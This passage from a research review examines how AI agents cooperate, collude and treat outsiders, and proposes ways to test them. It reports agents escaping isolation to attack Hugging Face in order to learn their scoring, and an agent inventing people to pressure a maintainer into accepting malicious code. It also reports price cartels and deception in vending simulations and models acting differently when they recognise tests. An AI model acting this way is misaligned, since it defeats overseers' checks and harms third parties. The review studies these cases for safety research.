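All of these figures except +0.043 differed reliably from zero. The O-Ring effects on quality and completeness are large. For comparison, following instructions one standard deviation better was associated with gains of 0.084 in quality and 0.057 in completeness.

#### Did more cooperative models work better?

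The results in the table give mixed support to Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that cooperative models make better teams. Models that gave more in the public goods game produced less accurate and less complete reports. Those that put more effort into the weakest-link game were slightly more accurate but less complete.

The O-Ring result is consistent across all three scores, but its meaning is unclear. Kumar and colleagues interpret it as a benefit of conserving shared resources. That interpretation fits if most models took more than 6 units, because taking less would then have saved points without causing failure. But for a model that took 3, taking more would have been the cooperative choice, and a straight-line relationship doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

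The two common-pool games have large, opposite effects on quality, which often happens when two predictors measure nearly the same thing. A model one standard deviation above average in both would gain 0.651 and lose 0.520, for a net gain of 0.131. When the researchers estimated the game tendencies separately from the report scores, the two effects shrank to 0.418 and −0.261, while the O-Ring effects changed much less.

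The equation also has no term for qualities of a model that the controls miss, so it treats the roughly 85 results from each model as independent evidence. In the worst case, the true intervals would be about nine times as wide (the square root of 85). The intervals for the O-Ring effects on quality and completeness would still just exclude zero, but those for accuracy would not.

In an experiment within the study, prompting models to think about what other players might be thinking brought their play closer to the best group outcome. The same prompt made the reports slightly more complete (by 0.023) but had no clear effect on their accuracy or quality. This is another reason to be cautious about assuming that cooperation in games carries over to teamwork.

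The budget hardly affected the scores either, so money may rarely have been scarce enough for sharing it to matter. A model's behaviour in games could still predict its teamwork for another reason, such as its ability to follow rules over several rounds.

All the agents in the experiment had the same goal, which is the more important limitation for people outside the team. Nobody had competing interests, as Ben does, or was outside the exchange, as Carla is.

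### How training in one setting changes behaviour elsewhere

In the studies of games and teamwork, researchers compared models that differ in many ways. Training experiments can change one thing and hold the rest constant, which makes it easier to identify the cause.

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI gave two models the same training for 95% of the computing time. For the remaining 5%, one model continued with standard training, while the other practised health conversations and was rewarded for traits such as honesty, caution and fairness. The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and its average score across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points higher. One test used coding tasks that the models could not solve honestly. The health-trained model avoided cheating 40% of the time, compared with 14% for the other.

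Training on conversations from many fields produced a similar result, with better scores on 44 of 53 tests and significantly worse scores on three. This is good evidence that training a model to behave well in one area can improve its behaviour in others. But OpenAI was testing its own method, partly with its own unpublished tests. The error estimates cover variation between test samples but not between repeated training runs. The benefit may not extend to bargaining or sharing, where treating one person better can mean treating another worse.

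This fits the weak correlations that Jagadeesh and colleagues found between tests. Existing models differ in many ways at once, so their scores can be almost unrelated even if a single change in training would raise most of them.

Harmful behaviour can also transfer between settings. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe work by Betley and colleagues (2025) and others in which models trained on a narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, also began to deceive people and give harmful advice. In Jagadeesh and colleagues' own experiment, training on inaccurate or unsafe medical answers did less damage to a model that had first practised good behaviour.

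#### Ordinary training and repeated games

Developers mostly train models to be helpful, but this training can also change how the models cooperate in games. Liu and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions of the same models from two later stages of training. They used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the payoffs favoured cooperation and the models could see the last 40 rounds. The base models cooperated 54% of the time on average. The rate fell to 16% after training on example answers and 12% after the final stage.

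The later versions also reacted more strongly to long histories. Averaged over six games, showing 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after the second stage and 11 points after the third. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model may respond to a defection by cooperating less, which leads its partner to do the same. Neither readily resumes cooperating, so a single defection could reduce cooperation for many rounds.

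Part of the fall in cooperation after training may come from models starting to respond to the payoffs, rather than from becoming selfish. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the base models cooperated 53% to 54% of the time, close to chance, however much their gifts benefited others. This explanation fits the Volunteer's Dilemma less well, because base models already responded to the payoffs there, volunteering 81% of the time when it meant giving up little and 70% when it meant giving up a lot. In the one model family that Liu and colleagues followed through seven stages, later training in following instructions raised cooperation again.

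Researchers can also steer a model without retraining it by using control vectors, which change its internal activity as it runs. Cook and colleagues used them to make models more selfish in the dictator game. The effects of control vectors depended on the task, and steering in general worked less well in a job-search problem, where a model accepts or rejects a series of offers. A change that works in a simple game may therefore have less effect on an agent that makes many decisions in a row.

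#### Training on games

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained two versions of GPT-4o on games and tested them in other settings. Each version learned from a few hundred artificial examples that gave the payoffs, the right choice and the reasoning behind it. One was trained to maximise its own payoff, and the other to also consider what would happen if everyone acted as it did, an idea that goes back to Immanuel Kant.

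The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull express this idea as a formula. A player gives weight 1 − *κ* to the payoff it actually gets and weight *κ* to the payoff it would get if the other player made the same choice. Suppose Anna's agent follows this rule and Ben's agent requests two hours. For Anna's agent, requesting two hours is then worth 3 and requesting the whole morning is worth 5(1 − *κ*) + 1*κ*, or 5 − 4*κ*, so it cooperates by requesting two hours if *κ* is above one-half. If Ben's agent requests the whole morning, requesting two hours is worth 3*κ* and requesting the whole morning is worth 1, so Anna's agent cooperates if *κ* is above one-third.

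An agent with *κ* above one-half therefore cooperates whatever Ben's agent does, so a greedy opponent can exploit it. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes the same risk in earlier studies, where ethical constraints encouraged models to cooperate but may have made them easier to exploit.

In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu report the moral version's results on standard safety tests. Its resistance to prompts designed to get round safety rules rose from 0.22 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy on questions that test for social bias rose from 0.72 to 0.97, but it made up facts as often as before.

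These are large changes for a few hundred examples about games. But the figures compare the moral version with the original GPT-4o, so they do not show whether the moral rule caused the changes or whether practice in careful reasoning would have been enough. Comparing the moral and self-interested versions on the same tests would separate these two explanations. The experiment also used only one model, which is now old.

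The original GPT-4o was very cooperative in the games. Its aversion to earning more than its partner was nearly three times the human average, and it hardly responded to changes in the payoffs. In the test closest to an agent's real work, pairs of agents repeatedly set prices for competing sellers. When a prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, the original model's prices approached the level a monopolist would charge. The moral version's prices were the lowest of the three, though still above the competitive level. The two papers report different results for the self-interested version. Lu and colleagues place its prices between the other two, while Chen and colleagues say that it settled at the monopoly price.

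When the prompt encouraged competition instead, the moral version charged well below the competitive price, which helps buyers but hurts the seller it works for. The original GPT-4o still charged slightly more than the competitive price. A model that cooperates with its partner in a game may therefore also cooperate with a rival seller, at the buyers' expense.

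## What has been seen when agents act in the real world

The best field evidence that machines can cooperate at other people's expense comes from German petrol stations, and it predates agents built on language models. Software that sets petrol prices automatically became widely available there in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used prices from every station in the country between 2016 and 2018 to estimate how adopting the software changed margins, the difference between the retail and wholesale price.

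| Local market | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| The only station in the area adopts | no significant change |
| A station with competitors adopts | +0.9 cents per litre |
| One of two stations adopts | no change in the average for the two |
| Both of two stations adopt | +3.2 cents per litre (about 38%) |

Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, report that the software's developers reveal little about how it works but advertise machine learning from past prices, sales and costs. Many such programs use reinforcement learning, which repeats whatever has earned more profit before. The software was not an LLM. Its developers also say that most stations let it run without human intervention.

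Margins rose only where stations competed, and in two-station markets only when both had adopted the programs. If the programs had raised margins only by predicting costs or demand better, margins should also have risen at stations with no competitors. In the two-station markets, the increase began about a year after the second station adopted, which would give the programs time to learn. Stations in these markets also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Much as with tit for tat, undercutting then stops being profitable, because the rival responds before many customers have switched.

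Economists call this tacit collusion because the sellers keep prices high without any agreement. Where both stations adopted algorithmic pricing, drivers paid about 4 cents more per litre, or €2 more for a 50-litre tank.

The main weakness is that nobody outside the industry knows which stations bought the software. Assad and colleagues inferred it from sudden changes in how a station set prices, including how quickly it reacted to rivals. The finding that adopters respond quickly to price cuts is therefore partly circular. The finding about margins is more reliable because the researchers did not use margins to identify adopters. They also used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a sign that its headquarters supported the software. This isolates the software's effect only if headquarters changed nothing else about pricing at the same time.

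The estimated increase in margins varies between versions of the study. An earlier draft listed under Assad's name put it at 28% where both stations adopted. Clark and Ershov, two of the four researchers, later gave almost 40% in markets of two or three stations where all had adopted, and about 15% for adopters on average. In the published version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) again found that margins in these small markets rose only if every station adopted. This pattern deserves more confidence than any of the percentages. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any company they mention.

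### Language models that set prices

No published study appears to have measured how LLM pricing agents affect the prices real customers pay. The newest evidence comes from simulated markets, where the agents can keep prices high without instructions to collude.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that pairs of identical agents that valued future profits held prices above the competitive level, by 57% with a recent closed-source model and by 22% with DeepSeek-R1. Differences between the two agents, such as running on models of different sizes, weakened the effect. If the same holds in real markets, buyers face a greater risk of inflated prices when competing shops all use the same model. The petrol data don't show which stations used the same software, so they can't be used to test this.

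The wording of agents' instructions can strongly affect the prices they set. In Garra's *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 set significantly higher prices under one prompt than under another. Garra then tried three remedies. A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but they stayed above the competitive level. Deducting the damages a colluding seller could expect to pay brought them close to that level. Adding a seller that set prices at random had the strongest effect, pushing the agents' prices below the level theory predicts for such a market.

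A plain instruction to avoid collusion worked much better in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, where prices fell almost to cost. The experiments differed in their models and wording, so neither result shows how reliable such instructions are. A seller also has little reason to include such an instruction unless the law requires it.

### Agents that bargain for people

Most research on agents that bargain for people also uses invented goods. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), for example, describes 2,160 simulated negotiations between buyers and suppliers run with nine models. In one trial, however, people handed over real belongings.

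In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold goods on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Each employee had a $100 budget and told Claude what they wanted to buy or sell and at what price. The agents then negotiated for a week without consulting anyone. They agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to exchange the goods. On average, people rated the deals as about equally fair to both sides, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

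Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same people. In the one version whose deals counted, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In two of the others, each person's agent had a 50% chance of running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

For the same item, a seller represented by Opus got $2.68 more than one represented by Haiku, and a buyer represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. Each advantage is 12% to 13% of the average price of about $20 and comes at the other party's expense. Anthropic also reports that Opus sold to Haiku for $24.18 on average and to other Opus agents for $18.63. That $5.55 gap is more than double the $2.45 found for identical items, probably in part because the two sets of deals covered different goods.

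Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. Both groups rated the fairness of their deals almost identically (4.06 and 4.05 on a scale where 4 is even). Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in three, so the rankings cannot show whether people noticed a small difference. The participants were also judging deals that never took place. Someone who had actually given up a bicycle for $38 might have looked more closely at the price, particularly after learning that another agent had sold it for $65.

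These results concern bargaining strength more than cooperation. If Ben's agent runs on a weaker model than Anna's, he may get a worse deal even if her agent does nothing greedy. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic controlled for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. This finding is less secure than the one about models, because Anthropic assigned models at random but people chose their own instructions. Some of the agents' other behaviour was error, as when one bought the person it represented the same snowboard he already owned.

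The office market was too small and friendly to show much about effects on outsiders. Simulated markets suggest that sellers could lose out when agents do the buying. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), agents traded in a market where sellers knew more than buyers, as a mechanic knows more than a car's owner. The agents took part more often than people had in an earlier experiment with almost the same rules, but trade was concentrated among far fewer sellers.

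### Two incidents during tests in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff investigated at OpenAI's offices with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scoring them. METR found that agents joined in though they recognised that this was outside their assigned task.

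This was collusion in the broad sense used here, because the agents cooperated at the expense of Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test. Hugging Face was in Carla's position, though it suffered an attack rather than a lost hour. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which resembles contributing to the common project in a public goods game.

The sacrifice may have been smaller than it looks. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and some of those that took risks had already concluded that the scoring would disqualify them. The agents also shared the goal of finding a way to pass the test, so their interests conflicted less than those of Anna's and Ben's agents.

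METR's account has limits. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important to the conclusions is missing except where the text notes it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, describes an incident from its own testing in its *Incident Report* (2026). An agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The agent invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

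This case is mainly about security and deception. The agent tried to take advantage of a maintainer outside its task, but the two were not in a social dilemma because the maintainer had nothing to gain from going along with it. Agents also cooperated with each other to some extent. One offered to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents used accounts it had left behind. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters. AISI does not yet know how far the agent treated the people it contacted as real.

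### Why incident reports cannot give rates

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%). Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in their combined 44 runs. The runs were not independent, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort and some agents built on what earlier agents had left behind. These percentages do not show how often an agent would deceive a neighbour in a task such as booking a loading bay.

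The OpenAI case has a similar problem. The 700 attackers were 58% of the agents that communicated, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the attackers were at most a few per cent of the total.

The rate at which agents harm outsiders in ordinary use can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many incidents occur or how many tasks agents carry out. Suppose ten incidents become public. If people notice and report half of all incidents, and agents carried out a million tasks, the rate is 20 per million tasks. If people notice and report only one incident in a hundred, and agents carried out 100,000 tasks, the rate is 10,000 per million, or 500 times as high.

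Publication also depends on the organisations involved. METR acknowledges that while drafting its report, it kept in mind that the report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators. Serious cases are also more likely to be investigated than minor ones, such as an agent taking a whole Saturday morning. Incident reports can therefore show that agents are capable of a behaviour, but estimating how common it is requires data on uneventful cases too. The petrol study had such data because it covered every station, whether or not its margins rose.

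### Carry-over outside the laboratory

No field study appears to have measured whether dealing with an agent changes how someone treats the next person. The petrol data consist of prices, and Anthropic's published results cover the deals, not how colleagues treated each other afterwards. Zhao and colleagues ran a trial in which people gave up AI assistants in daily life, but its main results were about loneliness and social contact, not generosity or trust.

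In the open-source case, a maintainer who has dealt with several invented contributors may be colder to the next genuine newcomer, but AISI's account does not cover this. Researchers could test for this kind of carry-over in a marketplace like Anthropic's. They could randomly assign fair or greedy agents to participants' trading partners, and a week later see how readily the participants helped a colleague with something unrelated.

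### What outsiders can do about it

People can object to what an agent has done only if they know that an agent was involved, who is responsible for it and where to complain. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) reviewed 63 public documents about agents to see whether they cover such matters. Forty-six were research papers, and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

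| What the document describes | Clearly | Partly | Unclear or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| A record of its actions | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 |
| A way to undo or repair an action | 2 | 38 | 22 |
| A way to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

The question of repair did not apply to one document. The only clear way to challenge an agent's action appeared in a general proposal for designing AI that people can contest, rather than in a description of a working agent. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's trip. The operator may have a complete record, while the passenger has no notice, no reference number and no way to get the mistake corrected.

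Shi and DiFranzo's review shows that people who write about agents often recognise effects on outsiders without explaining what those outsiders could do about them. Its counts do not show how many agents lack a complaints procedure. Researchers describing an agent's abilities have little reason to mention one, and companies may have procedures they don't publish. Shi and DiFranzo also chose documents that contained a lot of technical detail, and a single person did the main coding.

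Even an outsider who notices the harm may not be able to trace it. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain that the affected person sees what the agent did, while the company that supplies the model has records linking its use to an account, and neither can easily match the two. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its own, but identified the source only when its investigation connected with OpenAI's. Smaller cases would be harder to pursue. Chocron and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that learns that guilt-inducing messages reduce cancellations and ends up harassing people, who cannot tell which account is behind it.

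Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that human wrongdoers can be just as hard to trace, and investigators can already solve individual cases. But each investigation takes time and involves several organisations, while agents can act quickly and in great numbers. Chocron and colleagues propose letting an authorised body ask model suppliers to search their records on a victim's behalf. This would not help trace agents whose operators run the model on their own computers.

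Tracing the agent also helps only if the outsider has grounds for complaint, and Carla probably has none. Drivers who pay more for petrol are in a similar position. According to Clark and Ershov, a station that independently adopts pricing software breaks no competition law in most countries. Customers may have a stronger case if competitors use the same supplier's software. In 2022 and 2023, plaintiffs in the United States brought more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, claiming that its software let landlords coordinate on higher rents.

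## The case for testing cooperation before wide deployment

People like Carla have little chance of redress once an agent has harmed them, so it would be better to find greedy or collusive behaviour before a model reaches millions of users. Some of the reasons to test early have much better evidence than others.

The best-supported reason for testing first is that copies of a released model tend to make the same errors in many places at once. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, note that a few models dominate the market, so each one's biases matter more. They had six models make offers in the ultimatum game, where people typically offer 40% to 50% of the money. The average offer ranged from 7.5% for GPT-5 mini to 67.9% for a small Llama model. If a popular app switched from one of these models to the other, it could change what many people are offered.

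There is also good evidence that cooperation changes between versions. In Affonso's tests, it changed by about 30 percentage points between some successive models of the same class. Developers give some notice of new versions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), for example, announce new models and list changes to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. But these notes are for customers, and Ben may not know which model Anna's agent runs on.

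Markets can also take time to adjust to software. At the German petrol stations, for example, margins rose only after about a year. A short test before release would have missed this rise, so the petrol data support monitoring after release at least as much as early testing. People's habits may also adjust and become hard to reverse, but this is still conjecture because the carry-over experiments followed people for only a few minutes.

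Another reason is that wide release removes the comparison group. Researchers could study the petrol stations because some adopted the software earlier than others and some never did. If all of them had adopted it on the same day, researchers couldn't have separated its effect from that of other changes that year. Laboratory experiments can still assign people to different partners after release. Zhao and colleagues also showed that people can give up AI assistants for two weeks, but that doesn't make them equivalent to people who have never used one.

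A sensible testing sequence would start with games, which are inexpensive to run, and move on to more realistic tests: tasks in which an outsider can be harmed, then trials with people, and finally a limited release.

### Screening with games

Games take little enough time and computation to repeat for every new version. Kumar and colleagues report that, at the median, their six games were 67 times faster than the full scientific task and used 38 times fewer tokens, the units of text that models process. The time saving appears smaller in their other figures, where one pass through all six games took a median of 1.5 minutes and one scientific report took 10.4 minutes, a ratio of about 7. A reliable estimate needs about 20 passes, which take half an hour, or about as long as three reports. That is still far less time than the 420 or so reports they ran for each model would take.

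Games are artificial, and the evidence that behaviour in them transfers to other settings is weak. Developers should therefore treat a bad result as a reason to investigate, but not treat a good one as proof of safety. They should also look beyond averages. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that agents moved towards their partners' choices about as much as people did, but showed little of the mutual adjustment seen between two people. Only a round-by-round analysis could reveal this difference.

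Another objection is that a user's prompt can override the default behaviour that the games measure. The evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o to be selfish or moral changed its average behaviour only modestly, but Han and colleagues found that a single word in the prompt changed some models' cooperation by dozens of points. The model's role also matters. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that Llama 3.3 70B offered another AI about 92% of a $10 stake when playing for itself and about 20% when advising a person.

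Developers can deal with this by testing a model under a range of instructions, including selfish ones. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies for three group games. Half of the prompts called for a selfish attitude and half for a collective one. Each model first described a strategy in words and then turned it into a short program, which a developer could read and reject before release. The researchers then ran these programs in groups of 4 to 256, mixing selfish and collective strategies in different proportions.

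They suggest that, at a minimum, a model's collective strategies should produce good results for the group when they are in the majority. Ideally, those results should worsen only gradually as selfish strategies become more common. A developer could apply the same standard to an agent that makes each choice afresh, although it would cost more to run. Fixed programs are easy to inspect, but they may not match what the model would do if it decided round by round.

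Models may also behave better if they recognise a test, and Gemini 3 Flash did recognise a Prisoner's Dilemma. Chen and colleagues mainly consider a company that adds software to detect well-known games and play them fairly. They propose varying the payoffs, stories and rules so widely that such software could not cover them all. They also want regulators to treat the software like a defeat device, which lowers a car's emissions only during tests.

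According to Chen and colleagues, this kind of cheating would also be detectable, because the model would play fairly whatever the payoffs were. But they found much the same pattern in the ordinary GPT-4o, which nobody had designed to cheat. So the pattern can show that a test result is unreliable, but not why. A legal ban also doesn't help much if a model learns to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Comparing the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour after release is a better check for that problem.

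### Tasks in which an outsider can lose

A more realistic test would give the agent an ordinary job and record what happens to people outside it. Such a test can reveal harm caused by mistakes, which a game cannot. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) ran one in a simulated shop. When a search returned the wrong customer first, agents changed that customer's account and leaked their data. Both problems became less common when the search showed every match. The agents had nothing to gain from these mistakes, so a more cooperative model might have done no better.

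In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) ran the same tasks with and without everyday complications, such as a friend who asks the agent to change something only the user may change. With four complications at once, the average success rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. Claude Fable 5.1's rate fell from 96.6% to 56.0%. In their scoring, they also flagged irreversible effects outside the task, even in runs that had otherwise succeeded.

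The same approach would work for the loading bay. Anna's agent could book a slot in two versions of the building's calendar that differ only in that one includes a note from Carla that she needs an hour. If the agent books the same hours in both versions when other hours would have suited Anna equally well, it has ignored Carla's need. The test should record the results for Anna, Ben and Carla separately, because a single cooperation score would hide who was left worse off by the cooperation.

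Separate scores also help answer the objection that cooperative agents may be exploited or collude. Exploitation shows up in Anna's score. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tested agents against an opposing party and found that leaking information and giving in were among the more common failures. The opposing parties were LLMs, so people might have found other weaknesses. Araujo and Uhlig found that the models they tested gave up a large share of the money they could have earned, especially when the other player was human.

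Collusion between agents shows up in the results for outsiders. Andon Labs tests AI models by having them run simulated vending-machine businesses and try to make as much money as possible. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that this later model formed fewer price cartels than earlier models and showed none of their deception, but also earned much less. In other business simulations, described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, two equally collusive models would differ by at least that much about one time in ten. Fable 5 also interacted with other agents far more, which gave it more opportunities to collude.

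By August 2026, Claude Opus 5 was competing with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in a vending simulation. Vending Times (2026) reports that it finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, and broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. These counts are hard to interpret without knowing how the broken agreements affected buyers. Breaking a promise to a supplier harms the supplier, but breaking an agreement on minimum prices can help customers. Sol, for instance, proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) also describes customers' refund requests being ignored, which is plainly bad for them. The article cautions that the simulation doesn't prove the model would behave this way in a real business.

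### Trials with people

Finding out whether Ben will be colder to Dev takes a trial with people, because no simulation can show it. Each participant would deal with the new model, the version it would replace or another person, and then make a choice that affects a stranger. The trial should include the old version because developers are usually deciding whether to replace one model with another. The choice should differ from the first task, and some participants should make it a week later, so that the trial measures more than a passing mood.

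Such a trial needs many people. Suppose cooperation with the stranger falls from 50% to 45%, each person makes one independent choice, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. The number needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.50 − 0.45)² ≈ 1,560.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The next bracket measures how much individual choices vary, and the last is the size of the fall. Because the fall is squared, detecting one half as large takes about four times as many people. At a 50% baseline, Harrell and Traeger's odds ratio of 0.74 would mean a fall to roughly 43%, which takes only about 790 people per group to detect.

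Repeated play changes the calculation because one person's choices resemble each other. Ten choices by one person give researchers more information than one choice, but less than single choices by ten people. If each person makes *m* choices and any two choices by the same person have a correlation of *ρ*, the number of people needed is 1,560 × (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) / *m*.

When participants play in pairs, partners respond to each other. If both partners come from the same group and their average cooperation has a correlation of 0.5, the number of participants needed rises by half.

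| Design | People per group |
|---|---|
| One independent choice each | 1,560 |
| Ten choices each, correlation 0.5 | 860 |
| Ten choices each, correlation 0.9 | 1,420 |
| Ten choices each, correlation 0.5, with partners from the same group | 1,290 |

These figures assume the fall is still 5 points. Partners from the same group may magnify the fall, as probably happened in Harrell and Traeger's first study, making it easier to detect. If the partners come from different groups, each may move towards the other and narrow the gap. If the gap shrank to 2.5 points, the trial would need about four times as many people. Pairing each participant with someone who has not taken part in the first stage would come closest to Ben's meeting with Dev.

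Researchers who treated ten choices by one person as independent would recruit only 156 people per group. If the correlation between a person's choices were 0.5, a correct analysis of such a small trial would detect the fall only about one time in five. If there were no real difference, an analysis that repeated the mistake would still report a significant one about 40% of the time.

### Limited release and the cost of delay

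Even a good trial lasts only days or weeks, so the last stage is to release the agent in some places and not others. It would be better to assign whole buildings or towns at random, rather than individual users, and then survey the residents, including those who don't use agents. The people of interest are those without an agent, and they may deal with users from both groups if users are assigned individually. For example, if Anna has the new agent and a neighbour has the old one, Carla, who has none, deals with both.

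This takes more people than a laboratory trial because residents of the same town tend to give similar answers. Suppose researchers survey 50 people in each town, and the correlation between answers within a town is only 0.02. The number of people needed to detect the 5-point fall then almost doubles, to about 3,090 per group, or 62 towns with the new agent and 62 without it.

Monitoring also requires a record of what each agent decided and did. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that no liability rule can work without one. Asking the agent afterwards is a poor substitute. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, agents' statements about their responsibility for decisions were little related to how they had compromised.

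This testing takes time, and delay can also do harm. Anthropic tells its Claude models that the risks of being too cautious are as real as the risks of being harmful. People who would benefit from a new agent have to go without it during testing, and a developer that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. New versions also come out quickly. Andon Labs had tested Opus 4.6 by February 2026, Opus 4.8 by May and Opus 5 by early August, so a newer version could replace a model before a three-month trial of it ended.

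However, some stages cause less delay than others. Games take half an hour, and a limited release lets some people benefit immediately. Developers could run games and outsider tasks on every version, and repeat the trials with people only when those results changed sharply or an agent took on a new kind of work. A mistaken hotel booking is easy to reverse, so an agent that only books hotels needs less testing than one that sets rents across a city. The evidence on lasting carry-over is still thin, so the case for a long delay is weak.

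### What developers' rules say about other people

Developers already publish rules on how their models should treat people other than users. The most detailed example is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training. It distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should follow, from other people whose interests Claude should consider. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, but not to represent that side's interests. Claude should also be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous in return, and may be suspicious of hostile ones.

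This is close to the fair and reciprocal behaviour that worked best in experiments with people. Under these rules, Anna's agent may bargain hard with Ben but must not lie to him. The passage on negotiation covers people in the conversation, so it fits Ben better than Carla, who never communicates with the agent.

OpenAI's rules treat effects on outsiders as side effects. The October version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that spreads inaccurate and damaging information about someone, and recommends limiting side effects to reduce such harm. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world. Taking the whole morning might count as a side effect on Carla or as doing the job well, because a rule against side effects doesn't specify how much of a shared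 resource an agent may take for its principal.

Published rules also don't guarantee that models will follow them, so developers test whether they do. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that measure how well models follow OpenAI's rules. These tests can reveal greed towards outsiders only where the rules forbid it.

System cards, in which developers describe a new model's abilities and test results, sometimes include evidence on cooperation. According to *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), a summary by an outside writer, the card for that model (Anthropic, 2026) reports price collusion and deception in the vending test, where competitors and customers could lose out. Anthropic therefore disclosed unflattering results, but a developer that chooses its own tests can also drop a test, which makes it hard to compare versions or companies.

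### Disclosure, certification and insurance

Chen and colleagues want outside evaluators to run standard tests based on economic games. Regulators would choose games to suit the agent's job. A pricing agent would repeatedly set prices against a rival, and the evaluator would check whether the prices drift towards the monopoly level. An agent that manages other people's money would play the trust game, and one that allocates benefits would have to treat people alike whatever their identity. The evaluator would need access to the model but not to its code or training data.

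A certificate would cover a particular combination of model version, instructions, tools, type of work and permitted actions. If any of these changed, the certificate would lapse or the agent would need retesting. This addresses the problem of changing versions and prompts, but it could mean constant retesting because businesses often adjust their instructions. The scheme is therefore practical only if most of the tests are as cheap to run as games.

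Chen and colleagues suggest two ways to encourage companies to take part:

- **A safe harbour.** A developer that disclosed information about how it rewards its model in training, passed the tests and documented them would gain some legal protection. If the model later caused harm, courts would presume that the developer had not been negligent unless someone showed otherwise.
- **Compulsory insurance.** Companies would have to insure high-impact systems. Insurers would then have a reason to demand independent tests.

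The safe harbour is the riskier idea at present because it would make claims harder for injured people based on tests that may not predict real behaviour. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that much work remains to show that results carry over to other settings. Insurance premiums reflect only the harm a company may have to pay for, so an insurer has no reason to charge more for an agent that crowds out Carla if she has no legal claim. Disclosure has neither problem and would let researchers check whether the tests work, so it seems the best place to start.

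### When the rules of the market matter more

A deeper objection is that cooperative dispositions may not last in a competitive market. Tewolde and colleagues argue that training or prompting models to be kind depends on developers and users wanting kind agents. Willis and colleagues simulated what happens when users copy whoever earns the most. In larger groups, selfish instructions took over and the groups did badly.

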